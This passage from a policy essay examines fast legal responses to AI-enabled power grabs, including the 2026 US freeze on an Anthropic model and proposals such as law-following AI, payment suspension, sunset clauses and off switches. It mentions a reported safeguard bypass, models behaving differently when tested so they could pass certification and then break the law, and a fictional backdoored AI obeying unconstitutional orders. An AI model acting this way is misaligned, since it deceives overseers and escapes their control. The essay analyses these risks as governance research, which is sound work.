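| June 30 | The department lifts the controls |
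| July 1 | Public access to Fable 5 returns |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that, "until further notice", Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not say why the restriction was necessary. The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, Americans lost access too.

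Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown says that using these grounds to restrict every foreign person is unprecedented.

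It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a user sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The department had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could argue that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by training their own systems on its answers. But its rules let companies show a finished program to foreigners in the United States, even though an expert might laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

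The facts are disputed, as is the law. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares the two sides' accounts. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could turn the model into a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that uncovered a few minor, already known software flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that several weaker models, including Anthropic's own and OpenAI's, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the government has not published its own evidence.

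Six days into the freeze, two House members from each party sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026). They asked what evidence and standard he had used, whether he had judged other models by the same standard, what would make him lift the restriction, and who would decide. A well-drafted trigger specifies most of this in advance. In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that letters imposing such restrictions do not need the interdepartmental review that licence applications receive. He also said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

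The freeze ended through negotiation. Lutnick told Anthropic on June 26 that there were now "appropriate safeguards" for trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests. The company also promised the government expanded early access to future models. S&P Global calls the outcome a partial reversal, but Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, agree with the company that the controls ended on June 30. The customer dropped its lawsuit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), by Spencer Fane, the law firm that had represented it. The suit therefore left the government's authority undecided.

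No one outside the government can yet say whether officials stopped a real danger or recalled a product that was no more dangerous than its competitors. The government's earlier dispute with Anthropic makes this harder to judge. In February, after Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Harris and Cho report that a federal judge permanently blocked one such designation in August, partly because it violated the company's freedom of speech, while an appeals court upheld another in September. Hegseth publicly celebrated the June letter. That doesn't prove the letter was a punishment, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the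 government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. But a company at odds with the government could hardly be sure that it would be treated like any other.

Unlike a trading halt, the freeze had no end date, and it applied to one company while its rivals kept selling. It was reversible, since the models came back unchanged apart from the new filter. But its influence outlasted the controls. Kessler told Congress that developers who avoid the voluntary testing scheme now know the government has "tools at our disposal" to limit their models. The episode shows that a government can shut off a leading AI model within hours. It also shows that in the United States the executive has this power, which is little help against a president who is entrenching himself.

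### When the target is a rival

Unlike a market halt, a measure against a political actor can put someone out of office, and the harm may be permanent even if the measure lasts only a week. A candidate who lost access to campaign accounts and software for 18 days just before an election would get them back only after the vote.

South Korea automatically suspends a president's powers on impeachment. The rule that suspended Yoon had also applied to Roh Moo-hyun, whom the National Assembly impeached in March 2004, mainly for comments supporting one party. The Constitutional Court restored him after 63 days because his offences weren't serious enough to justify removal. During the suspension, South Koreans elected a new Assembly, and the small party that backed Roh won a majority, largely because voters were angry about the impeachment. The suspension therefore seems to have changed the election,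 though in Roh's favour. If the public had been less angry or the court less independent, it could have ended his presidency.

An actor who expects a fast measure may also strike first. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling imagined a householder with a gun who comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he fears the other is about to.

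Fear of wrongful removal could lead even a lawful leader to attempt a self-coup, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose staying in office is worth 10 to him and wrongful removal −10. He wants no extra power, so a successful self-coup is also worth only 10, and a failed one, which would put him in prison, is worth −20. If a self-coup has an even chance of success, its expected value is −5, and he would attempt it only if he put his risk of wrongful removal above 75%. If a loyal AI workforce raises the chance of success to 80%, the expected value rises to 4, and he would attempt it at any risk above 30%. The technology that makes fast responses seem necessary therefore also makes a leader who fears them more likely to attempt a self-coup.

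A mild response changes the result. If the trigger only summons the legislature, and a wrongful summons lowers the leader's payoff by 1, his payoff from staying within the law is at least 9. He then never gains by striking first, even with the AI workforce.

Pedro Castillo tried to close Peru's Congress a few hours before it was due to debate his removal. Many observers doubted that his opponents had the votes, so he may have brought on the removal he feared. One case can't show how common this is, and a leader willing to close a congress might do it even without a pending vote. But the case suggests that leaders who see a removal vote coming may be quicker to attempt the kind of power grab that removal is meant to punish.

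### Waiting also takes sides

Defenders of fast measures can reply that waiting is not neutral, because any system has to put the burden of delay on somebody. When one actor is entrenching himself, he gains ground with each week of caution, so refusing to act for fear of harming him harms others instead. Boris Johnson's suspension of Parliament gave him what he wanted for two weeks before the Supreme Court voided it. South Korea's rule puts the burden of waiting on the president instead.

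This reply is right about the harm, but it assumes we know that an actor is entrenching himself, which the two sides usually dispute. With the earlier model's starting figures, acting automatically on all 585 alarms instead of deliberating would stop 45 more real power grabs, but would also lead to about 445 more wrongful actions against lawful governments.

That trade-off is hard to defend when the response is removal from office, even without counting the leaders who act preemptively. A temporary standstill would do less damage because it could stop further staff replacements and keep the election date in place without deciding who should govern. If imposed by mistake, it would delay a lawful reform but leave voters free to judge it.

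## Proposed responses that would work at AI speed

A temporary standstill needs someone to impose it before entrenchment becomes irreversible and someone to lift it afterwards. Few published proposals rely on an automatic trigger to do this. Most are designed to speed up an existing institution or to build in limits that work without anyone declaring an emergency.

### Suspending payment for the executive's AI

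In *Liberty by Design*, a short book that includes the essay *Rapid fire governance*, Fisher (2025) proposes that Congress use its own AI systems to monitor the executive's. Congress's systems would read every instruction the executive's systems receive, every answer they give and the reasoning in between. If they found unconstitutional conduct, Congress could quickly suspend payment for the computing power the executive's AI runs on, and could restore the service by resuming payment. Congress would still make the decision, so the design would shorten the detection and deliberation lags without removing either.

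Fisher doesn't say what majority Congress would need, how long a suspension could last or how it would end. The missing voting rule matters most because, after *Chadha*, Congress needs a new law to suspend money it has already appropriated, and the president can veto that law. An accused president could therefore keep his AI running unless two thirds of each chamber voted to override his veto. A drafter could avoid this problem by funding the executive's AI for only 30 days at a time. Either chamber could then stop the payments within 30 days by refusing to renew them. But a hostile majority in one chamber could also threaten a lawful government's tax office every month.

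Other people have to carry out the suspension. If a cloud company runs the systems and shuts them off when payments stop, the suspension takes effect almost immediately, but the company could instead extend credit to a president it wants to please. If the government owns the data centre, it has already paid for the chips, and the systems keep running until the electricity company cuts off power over unpaid bills. American agencies may also keep working without funds in emergencies that threaten human life or property, and a president would surely claim that this exception covers AI used by the police.

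Models suspended by mistake can easily be restored unchanged, but missed pension payments are harder to put right, and a lapse in air defence cannot be undone. Congress could limit the damage by suspending only particular systems, such as those at the electoral commission.

Fisher illustrates the monitoring with a story set in 2030. A president tells the AI that runs the FBI to build a case against his opponents, and it refuses because the order is illegal. The president then claims that one rival is a terrorist working for an enemy. The FBI's AI agrees to investigate, while a North Korean AI plants the evidence. Congress's AI works in isolation, so legislators see none of the executive's secrets unless it flags something. It flags the president's request within moments, and a small subcommittee of senators approves about $10,000 worth of further scrutiny, but nobody in the story suspends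 a payment. This division of labour is sensible because software raises the alarm quickly and people choose a cheap next step that does little harm if the alarm is false.

### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that AI agents in sensitive government posts should obey their superiors only within the law. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen", which follow the law only when breaking it would get their boss into trouble. A law-following agent given an illegal order would refuse outright within seconds, simply by not acting. A court could reverse a mistaken refusal by ruling that the order was lawful, or an official could do the task by hand.

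The limit has to be in place beforehand because later punishment works badly on AI. In one of the article's examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner his medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden but not an AI one, because an AI isn't a "person" under the civil rights statute. The state itself may also be immune. Participants at a later workshop had many criticisms of the proposal, but few disputed that liability would deter AI agents in government less than it deters human officials (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*).

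Refusal also often replaces a disputed question with an easier one. The electoral commission's AI would only have to decide whether the leader had the power to move the election, not whether he was entrenching himself. The staffing order in week one is more difficult, since replacing each official may be legal. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people may be inadequate for acts that are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. False evidence can also mislead a law-following system, as it does in Fisher's story. Such a system would have done little to stop Viktor Orbán, who had enough votes to change the law.

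Someone also has to settle what the law means. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having the AI predict how a court would rule, but note that many rules binding the executive are unlikely to reach a court. The president can also issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. If the AI had to accept them, the leader in the recess case could have his lawyers write an opinion that the election may be postponed for two years, and the system would then delete the date without anyone having tampered with its software. If the AI relied on its own reading, whoever trained it would hold some of the power of a constitutional court. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require AI systems to reject a president's interpretation.

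Relying on judges creates a problem specific to AI. If one ruling changed how every government AI system applied a statute, a single eccentric or frightened judge could redirect the whole civil service overnight. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country. Nobody could know in advance which judges to pressure, though convening a panel would take longer than going to a single judge.

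Strict obedience also has drawbacks. In their workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to perfect enforcement, which people resent even for laws they approve of, such as traffic rules. It could also cause rarely enforced rules to have effects that legislators never intended. A system that refused every technical violation might delay flood relief because a form lacked a signature. The original article therefore focuses on the most important laws, such as core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

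None of this helps if the leader can retrain the system. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, adds that a system might only appear compliant. In experiments, some models have behaved differently when they recognised a test, so a model could pass its certification and then break the law when running a ministry. She wants monitoring to continue after deployment and suggests a new compliance review after major retraining or a jump in capability. Similarly, British investment funds already need their regulator's approval for some major changes.

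Patell and Guest suggest rules for promises between states that would also be useful within a single state. A government could adopt a public procedure for changing the document that sets out how a model should behave, monitor what happens if anyone removes a safeguard, and restrict who may use the altered model. It could also run its AI only on chips that reject uncertified systems, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose. But Patell and Guest cite an estimate that one flexible kind of hardware control might take several years to develop.

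*Rapid fire governance* proposes that AI systems certify other AI systems, beginning with one that people built and audited before AI took over that work. Each trusted system would then audit the next. If each audit in a chain of ten has a 95% chance of being sound, all ten are sound only about 60% of the time. The essay therefore recommends running several chains, each starting with a different developer's system. Three independent chains would all contain an unsound audit only about 6% of the time, but chains that shared training data or auditing methods would tend to fail together.

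### Locking or destroying assets automatically

Patell and Guest's "automatic degradation" comes closest to a true automatic response. It would lock or destroy key American assets if it detected an American first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. This is meant to reassure rival states by making such a strike harmful to the United States itself. Patell and Guest call the idea speculative and say it would take significant technical work. They also think the United States is very unlikely to agree today to give up its sovereignty in this way, and that it is far from obvious that it should.

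A domestic version might lock the executive's data centres if election day passed without a vote. Most captured officials could not stop it, because it would need nobody's consent at that moment. But the leader might have years to find and remove the lock unless it was out of his reach. In connection with escrow, Patell and Guest discuss a government keeping many of its AI chips in another country and using them remotely, knowing that the host might seize or destroy them if the government broke its promise. Few voters would be happy to give a foreign government that much influence.

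With the earlier model's starting figures, a trigger fires wrongly more than five times for each time it fires correctly. Destroying anything important on those odds would be reckless, and the country's enemies would have a strong reason to forge the signal. A lock that opens by itself after 72 hours is easier to justify, at least for systems the public can do without for three days.

### Powers that run out

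The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman designed an emergency power that becomes harder to extend the longer it lasts. *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written with terrorist attacks in mind, would let the president act alone for about a week. The emergency would then end unless a majority of legislators voted to continue it for two or three months. Extending it for another two months would require 60% of the votes, the next two months 70%, and every later extension 80%. Ackerman would also give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency. South Africa's constitution has a simpler version, in which an emergency lasts up to 21 days, the first extension needs a majority, and later ones need 60%.

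Under this scheme, a leader's emergency powers expire unless he wins enough votes, so nobody has to prove that he is entrenching himself. The 68% of seats that Orbán's party won in 2010 would have kept an emergency going for four or five months before it failed at the 70% step. But a party with two thirds of the seats could also have amended the constitution to remove the steps, so the steps would need stronger protection than the rest of the constitution.

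The drafter must also decide whether the percentages are of all members or of votes cast. Germany's Enabling Act received 444 votes in a chamber of 647 seats, or 69%, just short of Ackerman's 70% step. But many of the government's opponents were under arrest or in hiding, and those 444 votes were 83% of the votes cast. Counting all members, present or not, is therefore safer, but even that rule offers little protection when legislators are frightened enough. Six weeks after the September 2001 attacks, the US House passed the Patriot Act with 357 votes, or 82% of its 435 seats.

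A time limit also does little if the leader can renew the power himself. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president issues a notice continuing it. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than four decades later.

A leader who relies on AI may never declare an emergency. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose sunset clauses for AI systems' authority to make decisions, which would then need periodic renewal, as emergency powers do. In the recess case, a 30-day limit would end the new system's authority over the electoral commission around week five, about when the leader postpones the election and before the point of no return. He would then need the legislature's active support. But nobody could run the commission if its human staff had already gone, so the law would have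 to keep them on the payroll until the legislature gave permanent approval. If the system's authority lapsed under a lawful government, the government would lose some savings, but the work could continue.

Software can keep running after a statute expires. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a contractual "legal kill switch" that could help. Each AI agent carries a credential that the person or organisation it acts for can revoke. Others in the scheme refuse to deal with an agent that has no valid credential, so revocation works even if the agent keeps running. They also refuse to deal with unauthorised copies, which never had a credential to revoke.

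A sunset clause could make the credential expire after 30 days unless an office outside the executive renewed it. Banks could check it automatically before accepting a payment order from a ministry's AI. To defeat this, a leader would have to control either the office that issues the credentials, probably the first target, or many of the institutions that check them.

### Off switches, shutdown orders and statutory defaults

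*The Law of Stop* (2026) finds that no American law written specifically for AI provides an institution to stop a running system. State laws mainly speed up detection. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that California's SB 53 requires developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. A postponed election would not trigger California's 24-hour requirement because it poses no such risk.

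On November 30, 2026, Kornbluh described several measures that politicians had begun writing in the preceding weeks. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want the biggest AI companies to maintain a working off switch for their most capable models. A report that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, commissioned from a group of experts goes further, proposing that developers have to prove the switch works and that the state be able to order them to shut down a dangerous model. The company would carry out the order, probably within hours, and could later turn the model back on just as quickly.

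Both plans target dangerous models, but a model that deletes an election date on a leader's orders might pass every test for weapons or hacking risks. A developer's switch might also fail to reach copies in the government's own data centres. In the secret-loyalty scenario, the plotter runs the company that holds the switch. California would also struggle to use its power against a president, because states may not regulate the federal government's own operations.

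A shutdown power can concentrate power. Several leading AI companies are based in California, so its governor could cut off models that people use around the world. Before an election, he could threaten a company whose AI his opponents' campaigns relied on, and officials could stretch the word "dangerous" as presidents have stretched "hostilities". Vietnam's AI law gives existing systems at least a year to comply, but officials may request that a system be suspended or shut down sooner if they determine it risks serious harm. *The Law of Stop* calls this "a trigger of risk rather than incident". This trigger lets officials act before anyone is hurt, but it leaves them more discretion.

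A US law could make a state order lapse after seven days unless a judge confirmed it, which would prevent an open-ended freeze like the one Anthropic faced in June.

Kornbluh wants Congress to write default rules into law that take effect if an AI regulator misses a deadline, as Congress did for hazardous waste. Senator Mark Kelly's framework would give agencies six months to publish safety standards. If they missed that deadline, a default rule could ban the most powerful models from police and electoral work. The ban would start without anyone having to declare a danger, and it would end once the agencies published the standards. A six-month deadline is far too slow for responding to a six-week power grab, but the ban could already be in force when one began. Kornbluh would also let citizens and state attorneys general sue to enforce the rules, and the president cannot dismiss either.

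### Faster legislatures and courts

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt itself to superintelligence. But governments can help it adapt, which would reduce the need for automatic responses. If a legislature could decide in two days instead of 60, an automatic response would have an advantage for only two days.

Some ways to save time don't require AI. If Spain's government declares a state of emergency while parliament is in recess, both chambers convene automatically under the constitution, and nobody may dissolve the lower house until the emergency ends. Each chamber also has a standing committee of at least 21 members, drawn proportionally from the parties, that can call the chamber back between sessions. In the recess case, the automatic rule would not apply because the leader never declares an emergency, but the standing committee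 could act as soon as its members recognised what the staffing order meant.

Germany goes further in case of a military attack. If parliament cannot meet in time, a committee of 48 members from both chambers can take its place, though it may not amend the constitution. A committee this small can meet quickly, but it is easier to arrest than a whole parliament. Secure remote voting would reduce that risk, as it would have in Seoul in 2024.

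*Rapid fire governance* proposes giving every member of Congress access to AI as strong as the executive's best, and giving Congress as much total computing power as the executive has. In Fisher's story, the courts also speed up, and a preliminary hearing begins five minutes after the FBI's AI files its case. AI systems argue both sides, and a human judge reviews the hearing and decides whether a full court case is necessary. If it isn't, the systems erase what they have read, so an innocent person's records stay private. Such a hearing would be better suited to imposing a 72-hour standstill than to removing someone from office, because a judge with only a few minutes has to rely heavily on the AI systems' summaries.

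Equal computing power may be hard to preserve in a crisis. Later in the story, a North Korean cyberattack leads Congress to shift computing power to the executive. The president then asks Congress to approve a new AI that North Korea has secretly trained to accept unconstitutional orders. He hopes that Congress won't have enough computing power left for a thorough audit. A million citizens pool the computing power that the law guarantees them and find the hidden behaviour. The story is satire, but this weakness is plausible, because a leader who can provoke or exaggerate an emergency may be able to use it to weaken the scrutiny he faces.

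AI advice also cannot supply missing votes, which were what Hungary's opposition lacked under Orbán.

### AI delegates

If even two days is too long, AI delegates could vote first. Each delegate would infer what a citizen would approve from that citizen's known views, and a majority could authorise a measure within seconds. *Rapid fire governance* describes a similar idea, in which citizens' assemblies train open AI systems to represent the values they have agreed on, though these systems would mainly help people, companies and countries negotiate.

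The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues says that language models reflect most populations' views imperfectly, but that their answers can correlate remarkably well with people's. In negligence cases, models' judgments, like jurors', depend more on how common a precaution is than on its cost or effectiveness. But an emergency may raise a question that citizens have never considered, leaving a delegate with no existing opinion to infer.

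Small errors could also decide a close vote. Suppose 48% of citizens would support freezing a ministry's AI and 52% would oppose it, and the delegates count one opponent in twenty as a supporter. They would be right about more than 97% of citizens and still report a majority of 50.6% in favour.

Even accurate delegates would make it hard to hold anyone responsible. Voters can remove a legislator who supported a wrongful freeze, but no person casts the delegates' votes. The developer could say it only built the system, citizens could say nobody asked them, and the leader could say the people had agreed. Whoever trained the delegates could also use them to approve a self-coup. The delegates would be safer if their powers were limited to summoning the legislature or imposing a standstill that lapsed after three days unless elected members confirmed it.

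### The designs compared

Nobody has tried any of these designs against an AI-enabled power grab, so the speeds in the table are rough estimates. They leave out the time needed to detect the problem.

| Design | Speed | How to reverse a mistake | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending payment for the executive's AI | Days, or up to 30 days if funding lapses monthly | Pay again, though missed services may do lasting harm | Congress, the officials who make payments and the computing supplier |
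| Law-following AI | Seconds | A court ruling, or an official does the task | Whoever trains the system and whoever interprets the law |
| Automatic degradation | Seconds or minutes | Easy if it locks assets, impossible if it destroys them | Nobody at the time, but somebody must protect the mechanism beforehand |
| Ackerman's rising majorities | About a week at first, then two or three months | Legislators vote to restore the power | Officials who stop obeying once the power lapses |
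| Expiring authority for AI systems | Up to 30 days with a monthly limit | The legislature renews the authority | The office that issues credentials and the institutions that check them |
| Off switch or state shutdown order | Hours | The company turns the model back on | The official who gives the order and the company |
| Statutory default | Months, but it can be in force beforehand | The agency publishes its standards | Courts, and people willing to sue |
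| Standing committee with AI advice | Hours or days | The full legislature overrules the committee | Members who are free to vote and officials who obey them |
| AI delegates | Seconds | Elected members refuse to confirm the measure | Whoever trains the delegates and whoever carries out the result |
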